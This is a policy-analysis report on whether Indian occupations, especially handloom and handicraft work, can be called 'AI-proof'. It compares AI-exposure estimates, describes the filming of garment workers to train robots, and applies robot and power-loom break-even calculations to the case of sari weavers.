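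Goldman Sachs left out farm workers, who are numerous and hardly exposed. Ahmed and colleagues found that 56.2% of Indians aged 15–59 worked in 2025 and 34.4% worked outside farming, so about 61% of workers had non-farm jobs. If AI replaces and assists nobody on farms, the bank's estimate of the share of workers replaced falls from 8–12% to about 5–7% of all workers, and the share assisted falls from 42–48% to about 26–29%. This adjustment brings the bank's replacement figure down from roughly three to four times that of Mehta and colleagues to about twice. The original 8–12% amounts to 2.4–3.6 crore of the 30 crore (300 million) Indians in non-farm work.

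The rest of the gap comes from definitions. The bank's report, *Gen-AI in India: Jobs Crosswinds, Productivity Tailwinds* (title as given in Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs*, 2026), first estimates the share of tasks that AI could do. The estimate runs from 9% to 17%, depending on how difficult a task the bank assumes AI can handle. ANI's *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs* (2026) reports a share of 13–15% of non-farm tasks if AI can handle work of middling difficulty, such as examining financial records and checking regulatory compliance. Goldman Sachs then expects AI to replace workers where it could do a large part of an occupation and to assist them where it could do a smaller part. The press accounts of the report do not give the dividing line, so readers cannot use them to check how many jobs would change category if it moved.

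This rule also helps explain the large number of assisted workers, because the bank treats limited exposure as a reason to expect assistance. A shopkeeper who could hand over only a few tasks to AI might instead count as unaffected under an index with a category for minimal exposure.

The World Bank bases its categories directly on the level of exposure, treating high exposure as more likely to lead to automation and medium exposure as more likely to lead to assistance. Its estimates draw on newer work by Gmyrek and co-authors. They cover 90 low- and middle-income countries, including India, but the bank gives no separate Indian figure alongside them. Newspapers have nevertheless used them in stories about India, such as Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026). The report calls 4.5% of jobs "amenable to automation", but the bank's press release,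 *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), uses the stronger phrase "at risk" for the same jobs.

In Mishra's data, about 3.8% of Indian employment in 2025 was in the ILO's two highest gradients. The estimates of 2.9%, 3.8% and 4.5% are close, but they don't independently confirm one another because all three build on the ILO's work and would share any error in it. A test closer to the IMF's gives a higher figure. According to the programme of the *World Bank Panel on Artificial Intelligence for Development*, 7% of South Asia's jobs are highly exposed without being complementary to AI, compared with 15% in other emerging markets.

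The Great Lakes Institute, an Indian business school, gives a much larger figure of 197 million routine jobs, about a third of the country's workforce. Economists call work routine when it follows set procedures, and that includes work a language model can't do, such as packing boxes. The figure therefore does not belong in the table, and an official would need the institute's exact definition before using it at all.

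Estimates of how much AI could assist workers need just as much care, because they describe potential. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* reports that in developing countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate often already have internet access, while many whom it could assist do not. AI could therefore replace some workers before it helps others.

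Goldman Sachs also breaks its forecast down by type of occupation, and the expected gain in craft work seems to support Goyal. The jobs at risk are clerical (about 3% of non-farm employment), professional (3%), service and sales (2%) and technical (1%). The bank expects gains in physical occupations (4%), craft and related trades (3%) and machine operation (2%). Because the losses and gains each add up to about 9%, the gains look like a forecast of where displaced office workers will end up, and are weak evidence that customers will buy more craft goods. "Craft and related trades" is also a broad category that includes welders and building workers.

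### Where the scores go wrong

No commonly used index is based on Indian jobs. Felten's, Eloundou's and Microsoft's depend on American task lists, and the ILO's on Polish ones. Mishra argues that this matters less than one might fear, since the ILO index uses no American data and still gives a similar ranking. But that agreement shows only that Polish and American jobs resemble each other, and an Indian clerk may do different work from a clerk in either country.

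The transfer can fail when job codes don't match the work people do. The survey Mishra uses codes 5.1% of employed upper-caste graduates as managing directors or chief executives. Most of them presumably own small businesses, where they may serve customers, collect payments and load vans, but the indices score them as if they were corporate executives.

Broad occupation codes cause a different problem, because a group's single score can be badly wrong for an occupation within it. At three digits, the international list puts hand weavers in the same group as jewellers, potters and sign writers. The error can be worse when the score is weighted by another country's employment. Suppose a group contains two occupations that score 0.2 and 0.6. The group scores 0.5 if three-quarters of its American workers are in the second occupation, but the correct average for India is 0.3 if three-quarters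 of its Indian workers are in the first. For any occupation that might go on the list, officials should use the detailed ILO score or rate the tasks afresh.

If they use a language model to rate jobs, the results depend heavily on which model they choose. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, then weighted the answers by how important British workers said each task was. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. The order of the jobs varied much less, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Switching between versions of one company's model changed the ratings as much as switching between companies.

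National estimates that depend on a cut-off are therefore fragile when the ratings come from a single model, and ranks are safer. Averaging the nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although averaging cannot remove an error that all of them share. The ministry would do well to use several models, publish the range, and have people who know the trade review any occupation on which the models disagree.

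Scores also go out of date. Dominski and colleagues divide recent progress into chatbots, which people began to use widely at work in March 2023, reasoning models (January 2025) and AI agents (January 2026). Felten's original index predates all three. Eloundou's ratings date from the early chatbot period, and the Copilot conversations that Microsoft studied ended before reasoning models were in wide use. Even over the nine months of those conversations, the number of work activities that made up three-quarters of what users wanted from Copilot rose from 20 to 28. Dominski and colleagues therefore rate the same subtasks again for each stage, which is also the best method for a list that officials plan to revise.

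Jobs change as well, so an occupation's score can become wrong even if AI stops improving. O\*NET surveys each occupation only about once every five years, as Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) note in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They instead measured exposure in 9.4 million American job advertisements and found that average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, they attribute 52% of the decline to employers shifting their hiring away from exposed jobs and 39% to changes in the tasks within jobs of the same kind.

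India could fix several of these problems with its own survey. Ahmed and colleagues call for a survey of workers in different occupations about their tasks and how they use AI, because India has no detailed data on the tasks in each job or their relative importance. One possible model is the British survey that Henseke and colleagues used, in which respondents rate the importance of up to 44 work activities on a five-point scale. Its 2023–24 round collected complete answers from 5,784 workers. An Indian version would also have to record how many hours each task takes, since an important task may take little time, and reach self-employed people who work at home.

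The ministry could start by interviewing about 400 workers in each occupation it is thinking of listing, without waiting for a national survey. With a random sample of that size, an estimate that half of the workers do a particular task would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Samples drawn from a few villages or craft clusters would be less precise, because neighbours tend to work in similar ways.

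## Testing whether machines could do the manual work

Exposure scores cover only software, so a low score is no evidence about what robots can do. A tailor would get the same low score even if a machine that could sew a shirt were on sale.

Officials could not close this gap by having the newest chatbots operate robots. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested four of the most capable general AI models on controlling simulated robots. The models succeeded in 74% of screwing and twisting tasks but only 36% of tasks with cloth. When asked to fold a towel in half, GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally and Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it. Yet months earlier, specialised models trained on human and robot movement were folding towels reliably. Progress in chatbots is therefore a poor guide to progress in robots, which depends on a different kind of data, some of it from Indian factories.

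### The filming of garment workers

In April 2026, a video of Indian garment workers sewing with small cameras on their heads spread widely online. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traced the cameras to a factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, owned by the clothing exporter Pearl Global Industries. The devices came from Egolab.AI, which two Indian teenagers founded in January and the American startup Build AI bought in March. Egolab collects "egocentric" video, filmed from the worker's point of view, for companies that build robots. Its documents list Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI among these companies, but Scroll did not trace the Gurugram footage to any particular robot.

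The journalist Anumeha Yadav interviewed 20 workers at that factory and at a smaller one owned by an unrelated company, Pearl Apparel, for an openDemocracy investigation that The Wire republished as *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*. The filming lasted about two weeks at each factory. Staff gave different reasons for the cameras, saying they would show clients the quality of the work, measure output or help train other workers. Some tailors at Pearl Apparel opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and everything they said. Egolab promises in its documents that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on, but it could still record them first.

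Egolab offered factory owners a free efficiency report in return for access. A sample report put the cost of idle time at about ₹33,000 a day and described workers gathering near one camera between 2:00 and 3:30 pm.

Workers told Scroll that they earned ₹20,000–30,000 a month for 12-hour shifts, while a Pearl Global tailor told Yadav that he had earned ₹15,108 for eight-hour shifts and a little overtime. His pay rose to ₹18,500 in April after strikes. Longer hours probably explain much of the difference. The workers got a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras. A housewife in Chennai earns ₹250 for each hour of housework she films, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). If the tailor worked 26 days a month, his earlier wage came to about ₹73 an hour, less than a third of her rate.

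Egolab's documents describe volunteers who can withdraw at any time. But workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had obtained their consent, and a woman at Pearl Apparel told Yadav that her supervisor kept making her put the camera back on. Egolab's head of business operations, Arnav Kabra, said the company had taken consent "in our own way" and did not elaborate. Build AI and the two factory owners did not respond to questions. Most of the privacy provisions in India's 2023 data protection law, including those on consent, take effect only in mid-2027.

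The cameras got hot and gave people headaches, and many workers took them off or switched them off. One tailor said he would have preferred not to wear his if he had known it was for training a robot. Others doubted that a robot could learn their trade, and one of them asked Scroll whether a robot would ever be able to stitch a coat properly.

The practice goes well beyond these two factories. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month in the southern textile city of Karur, learned what her camera was for from the reporter who interviewed her for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). A Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, found that factories were paid to take part, while many workers were not fully informed. By contrast, Newslaundry's *Bengaluru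 market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that the vendors knew their footage would train robots, and that several had heard those robots might eventually do their kind of work.

### How the video trains a robot

Engineers turn this kind of video into robot movement in roughly four steps:

1. Software tracks the hands in the video and records the positions of the wrists and fingers.
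2. A model learns to predict the next hand movement from what the camera sees. It may also learn to predict how the scene will change, such as how an object moves when a hand grasps it. *EgoStudy* (2026) describes both methods.
3. The engineers retrain the model on recordings from the robot that will do the job, because a gripper cannot move exactly as a human hand does.
4. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong. The corrections become part of the next round of training.

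*HumanScale* (2026) compared two models on a two-armed robot that had to place a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and use a stamp. The model that had first learned from human video succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 40% for the other. With objects that were not in the robot's training data, the rates were 90% and 0%.

Companies want so much footage because each added hour helps less as the collection grows. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites research in which prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. At that rate, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours would reduce the error by about as much as going from 500,000 to a million. The largest collection the paper mentions has a million hours, and Egolab says it aims for 100 million.

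But video does not record how hard a hand presses. An employee of Objectways, a company that collects such data in Karur, told NPR that a robot trained to grip India's steel plates could smash a ceramic one. Skills also transfer poorly from one robot to another. In *RoboFolDeX*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from several types of robot. The models generally failed to complete a full folding task reliably, even when each robot could learn the task from its own data.

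### What robots could do by late 2026

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it changes shape at every touch and its folds hide parts of it. In the laboratory tests by Liu and colleagues and in *DeMaVLA* (2026), a two-armed robot had to take a crumpled item out of a basket, spread it on a table and fold it. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of clothes with a system that detects a missed grasp, goes back and tries again.

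Other robots have worked outside the laboratory. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) describes trials in Chinese garment factories, where robots from Aitu pick up pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French startup Gobano spent 18 hours folding towels in an industrial laundry.

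| Test | Task | Result | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeMaVLA*, May | Fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels | 92.5% success, 2 min 18 s on average | 20 trials per type of item, five-minute limit |
| People's Daily, July | Separate two pieces of fabric | 97% success | One type of product and one fabric |
| Liu and colleagues, September | Fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels | 95% success, 1 min 58 s on average | 30 trials per type of item |
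| Zhuang and colleagues, October | Fold six types of clothing | 75.2% success | 33 real garments |
| DeGeurin, December | Fold white towels | 99.5% success at 68% of a worker's pace | One 18-hour shift |

The most uniform task had the best result, and the most varied task had the worst. Two minutes is also a long time to fold a shirt. Even at the high success rates, failures add up in work with many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 97% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, only 74% of the pieces come through all ten (0.97^10). Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said his robots handle single processes well but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

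Robots do better with firm objects. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, describes a model trained on half a million hours of data that people recorded with wearable devices. The model then needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded cardboard boxes with 99% success in about 12 seconds each, compared with 34 seconds for earlier models, and folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. Generalist adds that some tasks it tried have not reached 99%. Robots are less reliable with small objects that need several fingers. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot hand screwed in a light bulb in 90% of 20 attempts but put a phone in place in only 60%.

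Kardoudi (2026) reports in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* that a master of Suzhou embroidery, a Chinese luxury craft, taught a robot hand to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch. This weakens any claim that machines can't make such movements. To judge whether embroiderers will lose work, an official would also need to know how often the hand succeeds, how fast it works and what it costs.

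### When a robot costs less than workers

The cost test can start with a simple formula:

workers the robot must match = (price ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly wage

Suppose a robot costs ₹20 lakh, lasts five years and needs ₹2 lakh a year for power, repairs and supervision. Spread over its life, its total cost is 20 ÷ 5 + 2 = ₹6 lakh a year. If a worker earns ₹1.8 lakh a year, the robot has to do the work of more than 3.3 workers to save money.

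Two of these figures are close to real ones. The Pearl Global tailor's ₹15,108 a month is ₹1.81 lakh a year. NPR mentions a household humanoid that sells for $20,000, or about ₹19 lakh at ₹95 to the dollar, though a factory machine could cost far more. The working life and upkeep are assumptions.

| Yearly wage | Robot at ₹20 lakh | Robot at ₹10 lakh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ₹1.03 lakh (the packer in Karur) | 5.8 workers | 3.9 workers |
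| ₹1.8 lakh (the tailor until March 2026) | 3.3 workers | 2.2 workers |
| ₹2.22 lakh (the tailor from April 2026) | 2.7 workers | 1.8 workers |

Halving the robot's price cuts the number of workers it must match by less than half, because upkeep stays the same. Borrowing raises the number. A factory that borrows ₹20 lakh and repays it over five years at 10% interest spends ₹7.3 lakh a year including upkeep, so at the lower tailor's wage the robot must match four workers instead of 3.3.

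The Gobano robot's eighteen-hour shift at 68% of a worker's pace equals about 12 hours of human work, or 1.5 eight-hour shifts. If the robot ran seven days a week and workers six, it would match about 1.8 workers. At ₹20 lakh, a robot that productive would lose money at all three wages. At ₹10 lakh, it would roughly break even against the tailor's new wage if it had enough of the same task to fill its day.

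Aitu estimates that its robot pays for itself in about 18 months in China, but the estimate does not apply in India. A robot there would have to save ₹15.3 lakh a year in wages, the pay of about seven tailors at the new rate, to recover ₹20 lakh in 18 months and cover its upkeep. Officials can run the same calculation for any machine, including a power loom or a kitchen robot.

### How soon factories might buy them

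Low wages are the main reason to expect a delay in India. Ravi Shankar, chief executive of Objectways, which sells training data for robots, told NPR that he expects robots to cost more than human labour. His Indian clients want robots for jobs they cannot fill or that are remote or gruelling, such as tapping rubber, dusting solar panels in rural areas and removing the stems from chillies. Power is expensive and unreliable in parts of the country, and his own offices run on large generators. Varied work adds to the cost, because a robot trained on one fabric may struggle with another. A workshop that makes a few pieces of each design would have to keep paying for new training data or for a person to stand by.

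One reason to expect a faster change is that machの success rates and wages have both risen quickly. On the tasks Generalist reports, average success rose from 64% to 99% in five months. The tailor's wage rose by 22% in one month, which alone cut the break-even point from 3.3 workers to 2.7. If machine prices also fell, the calculation could change before a single support scheme ends.

Indian workers could lose income even before any factory in India buys a robot. Indian clothing exporters compete with Chinese factories, which have a stronger reason to automate because, as Lou said, they cannot recruit enough people. He expects the use of robots across several linked tasks to start growing between 2028 and 2030. If that makes Chinese clothes cheaper, foreign buyers may move their orders to China and Indian tailors may lose work. According to figures cited by Scroll, India's textile industry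 directly employs nearly 4.5 crore people, though only some of them make goods for export.

For a five-year list, the low-wage argument is therefore strongest for varied work sold to local customers. It is much weaker for long runs of identical goods that compete abroad. For those goods, the ministry should include the competing country's wages and robot costs in the formula as well as India's.

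## Applying the tests to handloom and handicrafts

Indian handloom weavers mostly make small quantities of varied cloth for buyers in India, so robots are unlikely to take over much of their work in the next five years. But they have long been losing customers to the power loom, a motor-driven loom that needs no AI. Power looms make nearly 58.4% of the country's cloth and more than 60% of its fabric for export, according to the research institute NCAER (2025). Goyal's claim that "no amount of AI can replace" handicraft and handloom could therefore be true even if people in these trades keep losing income.

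### Workers, earnings and exports

The latest official count of handloom workers dates from 2019–20, when the Fourth All India Handloom Census found 35.22 lakh, according to the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026). About 26.7 lakh of them were weavers, and the other 8.5 lakh did allied jobs such as winding yarn, dyeing and pressing. Women made up 72% of the total. The 2009–10 census had found 43.31 lakh workers, so the number fell by 19% in a decade that ended before generative AI came into wide use.

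Handicraft workers are harder to count. Press Information Bureau's *Handicrafts at the Heart of India's Rural Economy* (2025) gives the number of handicraft artisans as 64.66 lakh, but elsewhere uses the same figure for handloom and handicrafts together. If the figure covers both, subtracting the handloom census count leaves 29.4 lakh handicraft artisans, fewer than the 32 lakh the government had registered by 2024. The same document puts women at 64% of all artisans. Neither official document gives the workers' ages. The PLFS records age, but its three-digit occupation codes group weavers with jewellers and potters.

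*Economics of Indian Craft* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Human Development for the Crafts Council of India, gives a much higher estimate. Interviewers visited 4,659 workshops in five states between December 2023 and February 2025. The researchers estimated from these visits that the two sectors employed 61 lakh people in those states, about 2.7 times as many as the Economic Census found in 2013–14. They applied the same ratio to the whole country and got 113 lakh, which they call a very crude figure. When the survey came out, the textiles minister, Giriraj Singh, mentioned both "70 lakh artisans" and "more than one crore who are working" in one sentence, according to ThePrint's *India's handicraft sector employs 1.13 crore but workers earn just Rs 270* (2026).

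The survey also takes the unusual step of counting embroiderers, zari (metallic thread) workers and makers of bandhej, a tie-dyed cloth, as handloom units. Multiplying the number of units in each state by the share making each product suggests that about three-fifths of the survey's handloom units dye or decorate cloth instead of weaving it. Official export figures include embroidered and hand-printed textiles under handicrafts, so adding a handloom figure from one source to a handicraft figure from another may count embroiderers twice.

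| Count | Coverage | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handloom census, 2019–20 | Weavers and allied workers, all India | 35.22 lakh |
| Official estimate, as used in 2025 | Handicrafts, with or without handloom | 64.66 lakh |
| Institute for Human Development, 2023–25 | Both sectors, five states | 61 lakh |
| Institute for Human Development, projected | Both sectors, all India | 113 lakh |

Earnings are low. The Institute for Human Development puts the average at about ₹7,000 a month, or ₹270 for each of 26 working days, when the central government's lowest minimum wage was ₹465 a day. The ₹270 is value added per worker, which has to cover any rent and interest as well as pay. The figure is also rough because at most 3.8% of units in any of the states keep accounts. Weavers in Shantipur, West Bengal, gave a similar figure of around ₹200 a day, according to The Statesman's *Textiles and garment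 exports decline 2.2% to $35.8 billion in 2025-26*.

India exported handloom products worth ₹1,330.96 crore in 2025–26, about 0.4% of the ₹3,25,339 crore that IANS (2026) reported for all textiles, clothing and handicrafts. Handloom exports came to roughly ₹3,800 for the year per worker in the census, before subtracting the cost of yarn. Even if these exports tripled, most weavers would still depend on Indian customers.

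Handicraft exports are larger, but officials publish two very different totals. One is ₹33,122.79 crore for 2024–25, excluding hand-knotted carpets. The other is ₹15,855.1 crore for 2025–26, according to IANS's *India’s textile exports rise 2.1 pc to over Rs 3.16 lakh crore*. The two must cover different goods. The lower total grew by 6.1% in rupees but only 1.45% in dollars, according to Press Information Bureau's *Quick Estimates for Selected Major Commodities for March 2026*, so most of that growth came from a weaker rupee.

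### What the exposure scores miss

These crafts look almost unexposed to AI on the ILO's 2025 index. Hand weavers are classed as handicraft workers in textiles and leather. About 0% of that occupation's tasks fall in an exposed band, according to *Handicraft Workers in Textile, Leather and Related Materials*, a Singulariki web page that displays the ILO's scores. The occupation's most exposed task is grading natural fibres. Singulariki's *Handicraft Workers in Wood, Basketry and Related Materials* also shows about 0%. Its *Sewing, Embroidery and Related Workers* lists all 12 of those workers' tasks as "not exposed" and gives embroidery a score of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

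People who run weaving and knitting machines get the same result. Singulariki's *Weaving and Knitting Machine Operators* lists 13 tasks, none exposed and none scoring above 0.21. The index therefore cannot distinguish hand weavers from the machine operators they lose customers to. Officials who want to cite the scores should take them directly from the ILO. Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* charts them by detailed occupation.

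### Six tasks in a handwoven sari

Much of the work on a Pochampally ikat sari, from the southern state of Telangana, happens away from the loom, because dyers colour the yarn in a pattern before anyone weaves it. One old weaver, Lakshmannan, said in 2021 that each sari took him four to seven days and that he made five or six a month, working 10–12 hours a day for ₹9,500, according to The Week's *Bandhej, Ikkat and Zari are everywhere, but India’s artisans are struggling* (2026).

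The first step in making a sari is designing it. An image generator can now produce dozens of patterns from a written description or a photograph of an existing sari. Design software then helps a technician turn the chosen pattern into instructions for individual threads. Together, these tools can replace much of the work of people who draw patterns for a living. They can also help a weaver who designs her own cloth, but many weavers have little say in what they make. In Uttar Pradesh, 97% of handloom units get most of their raw material from a master weaver, contractor or input supplier, who often specifies the pattern too.

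To dye ikat yarn, workers bind parts of each bundle to keep the colour out, then untie and rebind it for the next colour. AI can suggest dye recipes or help match a shade, but it cannot tie the yarn. At the cheap end of the market, though, a factory can replace the dyer without AI by printing an ikat pattern on finished cloth.

Setting up the loom means winding the yarn, stretching the lengthwise threads (the warp) and passing thousands of them through the loom one by one. Simple machines already do parts of this. Chintakindi Mallesham, from a weaving family in Telangana, built one in 1999 to wind yarn for Pochampally saris. Women had done that job by hand, with thousands of arm movements for each sari. His machine spared them pain and cut the hours of work each sari takes.

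The most useful digital tool at the loom is the electronic jacquard, which lifts individual warp threads under computer control while the weaver does the rest. According to the Press Information Bureau, weavers who received one produced 55% more a day, and their average daily wage rose 56%, from ₹360 to ₹560. The tool clearly assists weavers, although the figures don't include a comparison group of weavers who kept their old equipment.

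The same figures show how assistance can still reduce employment. Pay rose as fast as output, so the labour cost of each sari hardly changed, leaving little room to attract new buyers by cutting prices. If every weaver had an electronic jacquard and customers bought no more cloth, 65 weavers could do the work of 100 (100 ÷ 1.55). More intricate designs might bring in extra sales, but the official figures cover only production and pay.

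The ministry should record hours, as a second set of results shows. Weavers with new government-funded worksheds earned 42% more a day, but their working hours rose by 60%. If those are hours per day, their hourly earnings fell by about 11% (1.42 ÷ 1.60 = 0.89). Officials count the scheme as a success, but it would then fail the definition of "AI-proof" proposed earlier, which allows a fall of no more than 10%.

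Finishing includes trimming loose threads, washing, starching, pressing and folding. Machines already press cloth, and robots can fold plain items, but neither is worth buying for a household that makes six saris a month. Camera software could check for flaws, though a buyer or master weaver can do that by eye in minutes.

AI could help artisans most with selling. A phone can now translate a buyer's message, improve a photograph and write a product description in English. Few artisans can use this help yet. The Institute for Human Development found no reported use of online shops as a sales channel. In Uttar Pradesh, 93% of units rely on contract-based selling, and in Tamil Nadu 72% sell in local markets. The government's own craft site, Indiahandmade, had signed up 4,186 weavers and artisans by June 2026. Traders who deal with city shops and foreign buyers will probably gain first, and the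 weavers' share will depend on what those traders pay them.

### The price of competing with a power loom

The break-even formula for robots also works for a power loom. Suppose a loom costs ₹3 lakh, lasts ten years and needs ₹1.5 lakh a year for electricity, repairs and a share of an operator's wage. Its yearly cost is then 3 ÷ 10 + 1.5 = ₹1.8 lakh. Lakshmannan earned ₹1.14 lakh a year, so the loom breaks even if it produces as much as 1.6 weavers like him. If it wove one comparable sari a day for 300 days, it would produce as much as four or five.

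In that example, the power loom weaves a sari for ₹600, while Lakshmannan was paid ₹1,600–1,900 for each one. The buyer must therefore be willing to pay ₹1,000–1,300 more for a handwoven sari, or more still if shopkeepers add a percentage to their costs. Low wages delay the arrival of robots, but they do not close this gap, because the power loom is old and cheap. To close it, a weaver would have to accept about a third of his present pay.

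Many workshops say they are shrinking. The Institute for Human Development asked owners how their scale of production had changed over ten years.

| State | Handloom units: grew / declined | Handicraft units: grew / declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assam | 12.9% / 50.4% | 21.5% / 53.7% |
| Rajasthan | 32.1% / 30.0% | 24.8% / 24.7% |
| West Bengal | 32.6% / 48.0% | 17.4% / 36.3% |
| Tamil Nadu | 2.1% / 66.3% | 8.5% / 27.6% |
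| Uttar Pradesh | 8.1% / 51.4% | 7.3% / 38.2% |

Owners who had already closed down could not answer, so the true decline is probably worse. It is less clear how much of the decline machines caused. Many owners named competition from factories and imports, but in every state more than half complained of poor access to markets, and at least 40% complained about the price or supply of materials. Rajasthan's handloom units did best, and most of them make bandhej (tie-dyed cloth) rather than weave.

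### Whether buyers pay for handwork

Some buyers are attracted to handmade goods because they are handmade. In experiments that Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer published in 2015, people found a product more attractive when it was described as handmade. They were also willing to pay more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product. These results support Goyal, since a better machine cannot remove a preference for human work. The finding about gifts also suggests that being handmade is a greater advantage for wedding saris than for towels.

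Some Indian buyers pay a great deal. ThePrint reports that a Kanjivaram silk sari that takes a month to weave sells for ₹30,000 in shops. That price also covers silk, metallic thread and the dealers' margins, so it does not show how much the customer paid for handwork. ThePrint adds that the weaver gets no more than ₹7,000, but this is the survey's monthly average for all craft workers and probably does not measure pay for Kanjivaram saris.

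Participants in the experiments were told how the product had been made, but shoppers have to work it out or trust the seller. Printed ikat is fairly easy to spot because the pattern is usually paler on the back of the cloth, while real ikat looks much the same on both sides. That check fails when a power loom weaves yarn tied and dyed by hand. If shoppers cannot recognise such cloth, its maker can charge the handloom price for it.

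The commerce ministry could measure this in a few markets before it lists any type of cloth. It could show 100 shoppers a handwoven sari and a power-loom copy and ask each shopper which is handwoven. Guessing would usually produce 40 to 60 correct answers, so a score in that range would mean that buyers need a label. A second group could see the same pair with labels and real prices. Their purchases would show how large a premium handwork can earn.

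AI makes designs easier to copy, which could matter more to handloom than any robot. Handloom has been relatively safe in small runs because a power-loom owner has to recover the cost of preparing each new pattern. If preparation costs ₹10,000, for example, it adds ₹10 to each sari in a run of 1,000 but ₹200 to each in a run of 50. If AI cuts that cost to ₹500, it adds only ₹10 per sari in the smaller run too. The owner can then copy a design that sold well last week, make 50 saris and move on to the next design.

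In the Institute for Human Development's survey, 23.4% of units in Rajasthan and 12.1% in Assam already reported competition from copies. The survey does not separate copies made with AI from ordinary ones. Asking about AI copies in the next round would give the ministry an early warning if they become more common.

### What the law protects

India restricts some of this competition through the Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985, which reserves 11 types of textile, including certain saris, for handlooms. Government orders describe each type by features such as fibre and weave, so a power-loom owner can lawfully make saris that fall outside the description. The act reserves only the weaving, so it doesn't protect the people who draw the patterns.

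The Press Information Bureau says government agencies inspect power-loom units for reserved goods, but it doesn't say how many inspections or convictions there have been. India has about 3.85 lakh such units. As passed, the act allowed up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ₹5,000 a loom. The owner in the example above would save ₹5,000 on four or five saris, so a fine of that size would deter only people who expected to be caught often. In early 2023, nearly four decades after the act, Assam announced a drive against power-loom versions of its traditional cloths, which suggests that enforcement there had been loose.

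Labels work differently, since they show buyers which cloth is handwoven. The government launched the Handloom Mark in 2006 and had issued 29,402 registrations by the end of June 2026, while 815 shops sold labelled goods. The census counted 28.2 lakh looms, or about 96 for each registration. A single registration can cover a cooperative with many looms, but the label is still uncommon. The India Handloom Brand, which also requires tests of quality and dyes, had 2,305 registrations.

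Shops that specialise in handloom also offer buyers some assurance, if they stock what they promise. According to The Statesman, Singh told weavers in West Bengal that machine-made cloth from Bangladesh dominated these shops. He was campaigning against the state's government at the time, so the claim needs checking.

Geographical indications now cover 106 handloom products and 227 handicraft products. Authorised users can go to the police if someone sells an imitation under a protected name. The right covers the name, so it does not stop a factory from copying the pattern and selling the cloth under another name. A weaver can register a new design for separate protection, but a motif that families have used for generations is not new. So a company that generates a hundred variations on such a motif may well break no law.

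### NITI Aayog's plan for weavers

NITI Aayog's *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, the October 2025 roadmap that proposed the Digital ShramSetu mission, illustrates its ideas with Lata, a 40-year-old handloom weaver from Lucknow. She would have three tools by about 2035:

1. An assistant on her phone or at a village kiosk would answer questions in her dialect, such as why her threads break every 20 minutes. It would draw on loom blueprints, dye recipes, buyers' design trends and government schemes.
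2. A virtual workshop would let her practise new weaves on a three-dimensional loom, with feedback on thread tension, hand position and posture.
3. An AI tutor would adjust the difficulty, language and examples of her lessons as she progressed.

All three would assist the weaver. The roadmap predicts that the phone assistant would dramatically reduce downtime, but the user it describes is imagined. Its example of such guidance already in use is a Kenyan service that advises over a million small farmers by voice and text message.

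As a rough estimate, if threads break every 20 minutes in an 11-hour day and each repair takes two minutes, Lata loses 66 minutes, or a tenth of her day. An assistant that halved the breakages would raise her output by about 5%. That is worth having, but it is much less than the 55% that weavers gained from electronic jacquards. The assistant would also have to be right about looms that vary between districts. A trial could test this by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the weavers in a cluster and comparing the two groups' hours, breakages and earnings.

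Better advice would also leave Lata's main commercial problem unsolved if buyers chose power-loom copies. The roadmap notes that informal workers have poor access to markets and traders often pay them late. It proposes digital work records and contracts that release payment automatically when a job reaches an agreed stage. These could give weavers more bargaining power with contractors, if contractors agree to use them.

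### Verdicts

The verdicts below apply to the next five years and use the proposed definition, which counts losses to any machine.

| Task | AI | Other machines | "AI-proof"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Replaces much pattern drawing; assists weavers who design | Design software already speeds up the work | No |
| Dyeing | Assists with recipes and colours | Printing replaces tie-dyeing in cheap copies | Only where buyers insist on real tie-dye |
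| Setting up the loom | Little effect | Winding machines replace hours of work | No |
| Weaving | Assists through advice; helps rivals copy designs | Electronic jacquards assist; power looms replace | Only where buyers pay for handwork and can identify it |
| Finishing | Little effect | Pressing machines replace some work | Probably, in small household workshops |
| Selling | Assists, mainly traders at first | Little effect | Probably, in local markets |

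Handloom as a whole should not go on the list. The number of handloom workers fell 19% between the last two censuses, or almost 10% every five years. If hours fell at the same rate, that is the most the definition allows. To list the whole sector, the ministry would need newer figures showing that the decline has stopped. It could still list narrower entries, such as hand weaving silk wedding saris in a cluster where most cloth carries the Handloom Mark and weavers' hourly earnings are holding up.

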